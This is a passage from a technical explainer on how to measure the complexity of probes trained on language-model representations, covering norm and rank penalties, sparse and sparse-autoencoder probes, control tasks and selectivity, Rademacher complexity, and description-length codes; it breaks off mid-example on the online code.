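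Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, and it stays convex if the added penalty is convex. Rank is not convex, so the penalty uses the nuclear norm instead. Among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank, according to a theorem in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007). If the largest singular value can be as high as $M$, the corresponding function is the nuclear norm divided by $M$.

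The condition on the largest singular value matters, because without it rank and nuclear norm can put two probes in opposite orders:

| Singular values of $W$ | Rank | Nuclear norm | Squared Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 4, 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

The matrix with the single value 10 is simpler by rank than the one with three values of 2, but both norms give the reverse order because they mostly measure overall size here. With $M = 10$, the theorem gives lower bounds on the ranks of 10/10 = 1 and 6/10 = 0.6. Both bounds are valid, since the ranks are 1 and 3, but the second is too loose to show that the second matrix has the higher rank. Dividing each nuclear norm by that matrix's own largest singular value instead gives 1 and 3, which match the ranks. The two norms can also disagree, as in the last two rows, where the matrix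 with the single value 6 has the smaller nuclear norm but the larger Frobenius norm.

Which probe is simpler depends on what the researcher means by complexity. The matrix with the single value 10 uses one direction, but shifting the representation by 0.1 along that direction shifts the scores by 1. The matrix with three values of 2 combines three directions, and its scores are less sensitive to shifts along each one.

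The weight decay penalty also depends on whether the researcher writes the probe as one matrix or as a product of two. Suppose a linear probe is a product $W = LR$ and the researcher applies weight decay to both $L$ and $R$. The penalty for a direction with singular value $\sigma$ is smallest when each factor has strength $\sqrt{\sigma}$, which gives $\sigma + \sigma = 2\sigma$. Added up over all directions, this is twice the sum of the singular values of $W$, known as the nuclear norm. Weight decay on a single matrix $W$ penalises the squared singular values instead.

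The value of $\lambda$ doesn't measure complexity either, because its effect depends on the rest of the training setup. Hewitt and Liang tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, without adjusting them for batch size. For dependency edges, they chose 0.01 for a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix. Its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 91.0%. They chose 0.1 for an MLP with one hidden layer, and its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. They said finding a good value was non-trivial. Pimentel and colleagues expected any penalty on their linear probes to lower test accuracy, since the probes had few inputs and large training sets and were already underfitting.

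Without a norm penalty, the norm may depend on when training stops. If a linear probe can classify every training example correctly, multiplying $W$ by a number greater than 1 makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The loss then has no minimum at any finite $W$, so the norm keeps growing for as long as the optimiser runs. Two researchers with the same data and probe family could report quite different norms because one trained for longer. A norm penalty removes this problem and amounts to a prior probability distribution over the weights.

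### Number of input dimensions

Researchers can also limit a probe by restricting how many of the representation's dimensions it may use. Intrinsic probing is the search for the dimensions that carry a property. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) uses the number of dimensions a probe needs as evidence of whether the network concentrates a property in a few dimensions or spreads it across many.

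Finding the best subset is difficult. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so trying every subset would mean training $2^{768}$ probes. Even if the size is fixed at ten dimensions, there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ subsets. The 2020 study used a decomposable probe, which researchers can train once on all the dimensions and then evaluate on any subset. A probe that fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each tag works this way, because dropping some dimensions from a Gaussian leaves another Gaussian with known parameters. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) instead treats the subset as a hidden random variable and trains one probe across many sampled subsets. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) applies this idea to a multilingual version of BERT. Its method includes or excludes each dimension independently during training, with a learned probability for each one.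 After training, it searches for the $k$ dimensions that are most informative about a property.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used $k$-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most $k$ non-zero weights, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 properties and lowered $k$ from 256 to 1. One can choose the neurons by ranking them by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the property, or by training a probe with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights and keeping the neurons with the largest weights. This penalty, the $\ell_1$ norm, relates to the number of non-zero weights as the nuclear norm relates to rank. Gurnee and colleagues added a method that repeatedly retrains the probe on the neurons with the largest weights, and another that finds the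 provably best subset when $k$ is small.

When a probe needs several neurons to succeed, there can be different explanations, and the accuracies at each $k$ cannot show which is correct. One is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own overlapping combination. For example, in one model, three neurons in the same layer each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated inputs, but their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations that Gurnee and colleagues tested. Another is that the property is made of simpler ones. A network could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer, and a 3-sparse probe would succeed where a 1-sparse probe failed.

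Sparsity also makes sense only if individual dimensions are meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons in the networks' MLP layers, where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, making properties more likely to align with individual neurons. They expected no sparsity in the vectors passed from layer to layer, because nothing similar encourages properties to align with those vectors' dimensions.

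Hernandez and Andreas's results show that a probe's rank can be much smaller than the number of dimensions it uses. They started with a 10-dimensional projection of BERT's vectors and removed BERT's own dimensions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. The probes needed more than half of the 768 dimensions to stay within 5 points of the best accuracy, even though ten directions were enough. Hernandez and Andreas call this an upper bound, because a one-at-a-time search can miss a smaller subset. They also did not retrain the probe after each removal, which probably raised the count.

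A probe's size can also be measured by how many sparse autoencoder features it uses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested linear probes that used 16 or 128 of these features on 113 yes/no classification tasks, with vectors mainly from Google's Gemma-2-9B. They trained each probe only on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, chosen from dictionaries of between about 16,000 and one million features.

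The baselines were five standard methods on the original vectors, including logistic regression, an MLP and a probe on a limited number of principal components. To avoid selecting methods on the test data, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then recorded its test score. They did this with and without the sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates. The sparse-autoencoder probes were the best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. In a direct comparison, they beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. Limiting the probes to fewer features (a smaller $k$) lowered their performance.

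Using only a few interpretable inputs did not make the probes more robust either. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on safety-related datasets, but compared them only with baselines that read a single token. The Kantamneni team presents its own result as one carefully tested data point, not as a general judgment of sparse autoencoders.

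The number of features also understates how much computation such a probe does. The autoencoder computes each feature from the entire activation vector, using learned weights and a threshold specific to that feature. A probe on 16 features is therefore equivalent to an MLP with 16 hidden units whose first layer comes from the already trained autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained without the labels, so that layer could not have memorised them, but the probe is still not a linear function of the model's activations.

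### Rescaling and rotating a representation

Researchers usually measure complexity in order to compare representations, so it matters whether a measure changes when the representation changes in a trivial way. Suppose we multiply every vector by 10 and divide $W$ by 10. The probe makes exactly the same predictions:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10} W\right)(10\,h) = Wh$$

The nuclear norm is now ten times smaller and the squared Frobenius norm a hundred times smaller. Rotating all the vectors with a matrix $Q$ and replacing $W$ with $WQ^\top$ also leaves the predictions unchanged, but a probe that used a single dimension may then need all 768.

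| Measure | Vectors multiplied by 10 | Vectors rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rank | unchanged | unchanged |
| Nuclear norm | 10 times smaller | unchanged |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 100 times smaller | unchanged |
| Number of dimensions used | unchanged | may change |

A probe's rank stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the representation, which is an advantage over norms and sparsity. A difference in nuclear norm between probes on BERT and fastText partly reflects the scale of the two sets of vectors, unless the researcher rescales them first. Scale also affects training, because a given $\lambda$ penalises a probe less when its input vectors are large.

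This affects one-hot vectors in particular. Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot vectors along with $W$ but applied the nuclear norm penalty only to $W$, so training could reduce the penalty by making the vectors larger and $W$ smaller, without changing any predictions. This may partly explain why one-hot vectors do so well when nuclear norm is the measure of complexity.

Researchers can reduce the problem by standardising the representations, so that each dimension has the same variance. Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions. After whitening, two representations related by an invertible linear transformation differ only by a rotation, which does not affect the nuclear norm. But whitening also magnifies directions in which the original vectors barely varied, so a property that accounted for much of the variance and one that accounted for very little can look equally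 easy to read.

Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite the direction that a linear probe reads as a weighted sum of the model's own activation vectors. As few as ten vectors were enough to maintain the probe's performance, and the resulting probes do not change under affine transformations (a linear transformation plus a shift). They also found cases where a probe trained on a base model worked poorly on its fine-tuned version, partly because fine-tuning had applied a simple transformation to some subspaces of the representation.

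## How much can a probe memorise?

Weight counts, ranks and norms describe a probe's size, but two probes of the same size can differ greatly in what they can learn. Another way to measure complexity is to train a probe on random labels and see how many it gets right. The representation contains no information about these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe that does this well may also have memorised part of the real task.

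### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang build a control task for part-of-speech labelling in four steps:

1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for every word type in the vocabulary. "Blind" might draw the tag for numbers.
2. Give that tag to every token of the word, whatever its context. "Blind" is now a number both in "love is blind" and in "greed can blind love".
3. Train a new probe, with the same architecture and settings, on the same frozen vectors and the random tags.
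4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so each tag is about equally common in both tasks. They say the exact distribution isn't crucial.

To succeed, the probe must identify the word from its vector and recall that word's tag. One word's tag does not help predict another's, so the probe can only guess when a word did not occur in the training data. Control accuracy therefore has a ceiling of $s + (1-s)c$, where $s$ is the share of held-out tokens whose word types occur in the training data and $c$ is the probability of guessing correctly. With $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, the ceiling is 95.5%.

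The control task for dependency edges needs a different design because the correct answer is the position of a word's head, and some sentences would be too short to contain a fixed random position. Instead, each word type is randomly assigned one of three behaviours with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. If "love" is assigned "first word", its control head is "greed" in "greed can blind love" and "love" itself in "love is blind". The probe scores each pair of words using only their two vectors, so it must also recognise from a vector whether a word comes first or last in its sentence. But it has only three behaviours to tell apart, compared with 45 tags.

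### The results for ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes and MLPs with one and two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2) on the first layer of ELMo, using English newspaper text. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe took the place of the linear one. They started from default settings and tried to make the probes more selective by changing them:

| Setting | Default | Other values |
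|---|---|---|
| Rank or hidden width, part of speech | 1,000 | 2, 4, 10, 45 |
| Rank or hidden width, dependency edges | 1,000 | 5, 10, 50, 100 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Maximum gradient steps | 100,000 | 50,000 down to 1,500 |

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The last row is early stopping, which ends training before the probe can fit all the training data.

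The part-of-speech labelling accuracies below are in per cent. Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the gap between the two accuracies because of rounding.

| Probe | Settings | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
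| MLP-1 | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP-1 | Width 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2 | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP-2 | Dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP-2 | Width 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, MLP-1 beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain on the real task may come from its greater power rather than from finding more in ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a lot, getting 71.2% of the random tags right.

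The rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with ten hidden units both have 10 × (1,024 + 45) = 10,690 weights, yet the MLP got 80.6% of the control labels right and the linear probe 64.0%. The ten-unit MLP even memorised more than the unrestricted linear probe, whose matrix has 46,080 entries. A weight count would put those two in the opposite order. (Of the two widths that Hewitt and Liang give for this MLP, 10 is the one in their table.)

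Dropout, the method probing studies use most often to limit complexity, did little to make the MLPs more selective. Weight decay made them more selective only at some values. Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to learn an arbitrary tag for each word. Early stopping had little effect on this task.

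The results for dependency edges were less clear:

| Probe | Settings | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-1 | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP-1 | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
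| MLP-2 | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP-2 | Dropout 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP-2 | Width 50 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

A negative selectivity means the probe learned the random attachments better than the real ones. This can happen even if ELMo encodes syntax, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and have different ceilings. Selectivity is easier to interpret as a comparison between probes on one task than as an absolute number.

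Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 and 1.3 as the default selectivities of the bilinear probe and MLP-2, but their table lists those figures for the probes with dropout. According to the table, dropout more than doubled the bilinear probe's selectivity. It also made that probe considerably more selective than their recommended weight decay did, with accuracy 0.6 points lower. Their finding that dropout doesn't help therefore holds for the MLPs but not for the bilinear probe.

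They also conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, because MLPs were the most accurate probes on this task even after tuning for selectivity. Among the tuned probes, MLP-2 was more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), but MLP-1 was slightly less accurate.

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on parts of speech with default settings and compared their errors to see whether selective and unselective probes make different mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases, as in "rental equipment", but they often labelled singular proper nouns that end in "s", such as the company name "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that an MLP can detect separately that a word looks plural and that it is a proper noun, and then combine the two. If so, the MLP's label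 comes partly from the probe itself, and a linear probe reflects what ELMo represents more faithfully.

### Random labels for word tokens

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues measure memorisation by training the probe on the original training vectors with the labels shuffled over all the tokens. They call the probe's accuracy on those same training examples the label-shuffled complexity. The idea comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which showed that many neural networks can perfectly fit a training set with random labels.

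This differs from a control task in two ways. Each token of "blind" has its own random tag, while in a control task they all share one. The probe is also scored on its training examples, whereas Hewitt and Liang used held-out text. It has to be scored this way because learning that the 40th token of "blind" has the label VERB does not help with a new token of "blind", so held-out accuracy would be at chance however much the probe had memorised.

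The type of representation affects the two measures in opposite ways. Suppose "blind" occurs twice in the training data, and the shuffle labels one token NOUN and the other VERB. BERT gives the two tokens different vectors, so a large enough probe can learn both labels. fastText gives them the same vector, so any probe must predict the same label for both and can get at most one right. Label-shuffled complexity therefore cannot reach 100% on fastText, one-hot or random vectors, however large the probe is. The control task, in contrast, is easy with one-hot vectors, because the random tag depends only on the word and a linear probe can store a separate tag for each word. When researchers plot accuracy against label-shuffled complexity, the same architecture can therefore land at different points on the complexity axis for different representations.

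Pimentel and colleagues also define a fully shuffled complexity, which shuffles the words as well as the labels. The network processes random word sequences with natural word frequencies but no grammar. Networks memorise labels more easily when their inputs have structure, so the fully shuffled measure reflects a more general ability to memorise. The gap between the two measures shows how much a probe family benefits from the structure of real sentences. Shuffling the words makes no difference to fastText, one-hot or random vectors, which ignore context.

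For English dependency parsing, the probes memorised much less when the words were in random order. For part-of-speech and arc labelling, switching between the two measures barely changed how the representations compared.

Pimentel and colleagues chose these measures partly because they work for any kind of probe, whereas a nuclear norm cannot compare a linear probe with an MLP. Memorisation tests also leave the training procedure unchanged and need no prior distribution over the weights, but they require more training runs. Pimentel and colleagues trained each MLP architecture on the real data and again on each shuffled version.

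### The connection to Rademacher complexity

For a task with two labels, accuracy on random labels is closely related to Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the training vectors, and write the two labels as +1 and −1. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the definition for a family $\mathcal{H}$ as

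$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{y}{\text{mean}}\;\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; \frac{y_1 h(x_1) + \dots + y_m h(x_m)}{m}$$

Each $y_i$ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $h(x_i)$ is the probe's prediction. The maximum is over all probes in the family, so it gives the best fit to these labels, and the mean is over all possible labellings.

The product $y_i h(x_i)$ is +1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong. If a probe gets a share $a$ of the labels right, the average of the products is

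$$a \cdot (+1) + (1 - a)\cdot(-1) = 2a - 1$$

The probe with the largest average is therefore the one with the highest training accuracy. If $a$ is now the best training accuracy in the family, averaged over random labellings, the Rademacher complexity is $2a - 1$. A family that can fit every labelling has $a = 1$ and complexity 1. A family with only one probe has complexity 0, because that probe gets half the labels right on average.

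A family's complexity also depends on the number of examples. Suppose a family has two probes, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. With two randomly labelled examples, the labels agree half the time, and one of the probes then gets both right. Otherwise each probe gets one right, so $a = 0.75$ and the complexity is 0.5. With 10,000 examples, the same family has a complexity of about 0.008. Likewise, a linear probe with a constant can perfectly fit any labelling of 769 BERT-base vectors, provided none of them is redundant (an average of others, for example), but it can perfectly fit very few of the possible labellings of 10,000 vectors.

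Rademacher complexity also limits how far a probe's results on new data can fall short of its training results. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every probe in the family has an error rate on new data of at most

$$\text{training error} + \mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.04. If the family reaches an average of 55% accuracy on random labels, its complexity is 0.1, and a probe's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most about 0.14. A family that fits random labels perfectly has complexity 1, which makes the bound uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. The networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* fit random labels perfectly, yet many of them still do well on real data. A high score on random labels shows that a probe could have memorised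 its training data, but not that it did so on the real task.

Label-shuffled complexity only approximates this quantity. Gradient descent may miss the best probe in the family, so the measured $a$ is a lower bound. Shuffling also preserves how often each label occurs, while the definition uses evenly balanced labels. If only 10% of tokens have a property, a probe that always answers "no" gets 90% of the shuffled labels right, and the formula gives 0.8 even though the probe has memorised nothing. With more than two labels, $2a - 1$ no longer applies, and Becker and colleagues use the accuracy on random labels directly as a proxy.

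Pimentel and colleagues contrast Rademacher complexity with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of probes can label in every possible way. The VC dimension assumes the most favourable choice of examples, so it does not depend on any dataset. For the linear probe on BERT-base vectors, it is 769. Rademacher complexity is calculated on the researcher's own examples, so the representation affects the result.

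### The representation affects memorisation

Hewitt and Liang write that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute this. They use GPT-2 itself as the classifier instead of training one on its vectors. They add one new token per tag, give GPT-2 the sentence followed by the word in question, and read the tag from its prediction of the next token. They train only a prefix of 200 vectors, which GPT-2 processes before the sentence.

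They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The accuracies for part-of-speech labelling, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
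| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three because it learns the random tags best. On the random network, however, it learns almost nothing. It scores about the same there as always choosing the most common tag, which would get 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task. So the selectivity test suggests that prompting learns a great deal by itself, while the random network test suggests that it learns very little.

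Li and colleagues explain the contradiction by pointing out that all three methods memorised less from the random network than from the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's description of the task implies the same, because a probe must first identify the word from its vector, which is easier with some vectors than others.

In their own measurements, the linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 75.7% with an untrained network on top of ELMo's input vectors. The untrained network made memorising easier here but harder in GPT-2. A likely reason is that the ELMo baseline kept ELMo's trained input vectors and left only the layers above them untrained, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

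Becker and colleagues found an even larger effect in image recognition. They attached a linear layer to a network and trained it to predict a fixed random label for each training image, while the rest of the network trained only on the real labels. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the linear layer eventually got about 70% of the random labels right. When they kept the network at its random starting weights and trained only the linear layer, it could not fit the random labels. In the trained network, a linear layer attached after the first transformer block got almost none right, and accuracy rose with depth. How many random labels a linear layer can fit therefore depends on its input, and Becker and colleagues treat its accuracy as a measure of the network's memorisation.

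Li and colleagues' test on a random network doesn't isolate the probe either. A prompting prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so resetting the weights damages the classifier as well as the representation. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the prefix may steer a trained network, while the noise in a random one prevents it from learning. Their MLP probe also received a learned mixture of layers, while their linear probe received only the last layer, which may explain part of the gap between the two probes' control accuracies.

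Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same vectors, as in Hewitt and Liang's sweep on ELMo's first layer. If the representation also changes, a difference in selectivity may mean that the word's identity is easier to decode from one set of vectors.

### Controls for large language models

Researchers who probe recent language models still use the original design. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains linear probes on two Pythia models for parts of speech, dependency relations, named entities and other properties. It assigns each word type a random label, as Hewitt and Liang did, extends the method to numerical properties, and averages the accuracies over several random seeds before subtracting control accuracy from task accuracy.

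Other work assigns random labels to something other than word types, which can change what the control measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning word types. If each input occurs only once, memorising its label cannot help on held-out data, so control accuracy will be near chance even for a very powerful probe. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual multiple-choice test a random answer from A to D and reports a selectivity above 25 points where the model produces its answer. If its cross-validation keeps questions separate, as is usual, control accuracy should be about 25% for any probe. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance, which is a poor measure of the probe's capacity.

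*Cosine Misleads* draws its control labels with equal probability for each letter, but among the 191 real answers A was correct 71 times and D 23 times. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and 25% on the control, for a selectivity of 12 points without using its input. Hewitt and Liang avoid this by drawing control labels at the frequencies of the real ones.

Training a probe on shuffled labels and scoring it on held-out data also cannot show that the probe is simple, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled label would still score at chance on new examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which probes models that answer questions from retrieved documents, shuffling the three class labels reduced average accuracy to 33.2%, almost exactly chance. The 13 models ranged from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, and all the results lay between 32.6%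 and 34.1%. The test is still a useful check for mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines a shuffled-label check with two others. One uses a random matrix to compress each vector to 64 numbers, to see how much of the information survives. The other replaces the vectors with counts of short character sequences in the text, weighted by how distinctive each sequence is, to see how well a classifier can do without the model.

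Memorisation remains a practical problem with larger probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units and reported a memorisation fraction of 0.72. It counts a probe as memorising when the correct answer is among the probe's top ten guesses for fewer than 10% of test examples. It accepts a result only if the probe also does better on the real task than on a control task.

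When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a probe may be able to use a token's position in the text as a shortcut, without recognising any words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied the vector at each token of such a chain of thought into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Earlier vectors recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could predict the labels fairly well just by estimating how far along the chain each vector comes from.

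They therefore used two controls. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. It is the control task of Hewitt and Liang with positions in place of word types, and a probe can use what it memorises because the positions recur in the held-out questions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on which question a vector comes from. Averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, were:

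| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The linear probes could memorise arbitrary labels for positions to some extent, and the real differences between positions gave them only a small advantage. All 50 probes at these layers did better on the real labels than on the within-position control, but one did worse than the origin control. On a test of causal judgement, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, about 0.02 less than the control probe.

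*Refit the Probe* (2026) also controls for position, in small networks that track a changing state, such as the nesting of brackets. It gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. On the bracket task, probes trained on the swapped labels scored about 24%, which is what position alone allows, while probes trained on the real labels scored 100%. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) tests position without random labels. It divides each chain of reasoning into 50 equal intervals and trains a classifier to predict, from position alone, which reasoning operation the model is performing. Position was informative, especially for operations that usually come at the start or end, but the probe on the model's vectors did better for every operation in all three models. That probe could also distinguish the operations when tested within each fifth of the chain.

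Some researchers argue that a careful dataset makes a control task unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, uses data in which a probe cannot work out the answer just from knowing which word it has received. Its probe is a single linear layer without a constant, which leaves little room for memorising. The argument covers the shortcut that Hewitt and Liang had in mind, and they also mention careful task design as a way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

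## What does description length measure?

Description length is a single number of bits that counts both the probe's errors and the size of the probe itself. It needs only the real labels, whereas a memorisation test trains the probe again on random labels. It is based on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model is the one that compresses the data most once the model's own size is counted. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced it to probing as a replacement for accuracy.

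### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Alice has a list of representations and their labels. Bob has the same representations in the same order, but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With four classes, she can always use 2 bits per label. If the representations help to predict the labels, she can use fewer.

Suppose that for one vector they agree on these probabilities: noun 1/2, verb 1/4, adjective 1/8 and adverb 1/8. They can then use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where each one ends. A label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which here means 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, or 1.75 on average. Most probabilities are not neat powers of one half, but if Alice encodes all the labels together, she loses at most one bit on the whole sequence. With a probe $p(y \mid x)$ that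 both of them hold, the total is

$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Description length is the cross-entropy loss used to train a probe, summed over the examples and expressed in bits. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the probe's confidence. A wrong prediction that gave the correct label a probability of 0.4 adds 1.3 bits, and one that gave it 0.001 adds 10. Voita and Titov calculate these lengths without building an actual encoder.

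The formula assumes that Bob already has the probe, but Alice trained it on labels that he has not seen. If the count left out the probe, she could train a very large MLP to memorise every label, and the cross-entropy would fall almost to zero because the weights would store the labels. A fair count therefore has to include the bits needed to send Bob the probe.

Description length also distinguishes between lossless representations, which all have the same mutual information with the labels. If one of them needs a much more complex probe, the labels take more bits to send. Voita and Titov calculate description length in two ways, with a variational code and an online code.

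### The variational code

The most direct method is to send the weights $\theta$ first and then the labels:

$$L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

To calculate $L(\theta)$, the number of bits needed to send the weights, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior, a probability distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights. Weights that are likely under the prior take fewer bits. But sending every weight at a fixed precision is wasteful. Voita and Titov's main probe, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, has about 2.07 million weights. At 10 bits each, they would take 20.7 million bits, while sending all 950,028 training labels without a probe takes only a little over 5 million.

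Most weights do not need that much precision. In the variational code, Alice describes each weight by a distribution, such as a Gaussian with its own mean and spread, and uses a wide spread where the exact value hardly matters. If $\beta$ is the distribution over all the weights, the codelength is

$$L^{\mathrm{var}}_\beta = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big]$$

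The second term is the expected value of $L_{p_\theta}$, the code length of the labels, when the weights $\theta$ are drawn from $\beta$. The first is the code length of the probe, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from the prior or becomes narrower. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.3 bits, and one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. A weight that keeps the prior distribution adds 0 bits.

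The bits-back argument justifies counting only the difference between the two distributions, even though Alice must send a particular set of weights. She uses a string of random bits to pick the weights from $\beta$. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out $\beta$ and recover that string, so it counts as an extra message and its length is subtracted from the total.

Researchers use this codelength as the training loss, so training keeps a weight precise only if the precision shortens the code for the labels by more than it lengthens the code for the weights. Voita and Titov also used a prior that favours sparse networks, taken from a compression method by Louizos and colleagues. Training with this prior removes whole neurons, so the researcher can see how large a probe the task needed.

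### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and its training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on the first two blocks to encode the third, and so on. Bob can always reproduce Alice's probe because he already has the labels that it was trained on. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and there are $K$ classes, the codelength is

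$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of block $i$, which is the cross-entropy in bits, added up over the block's labels, of a probe trained on all the earlier blocks.

As an example, take 1,000 labels, four classes, and blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Suppose that probes on two representations, A and B, need the following numbers of bits:

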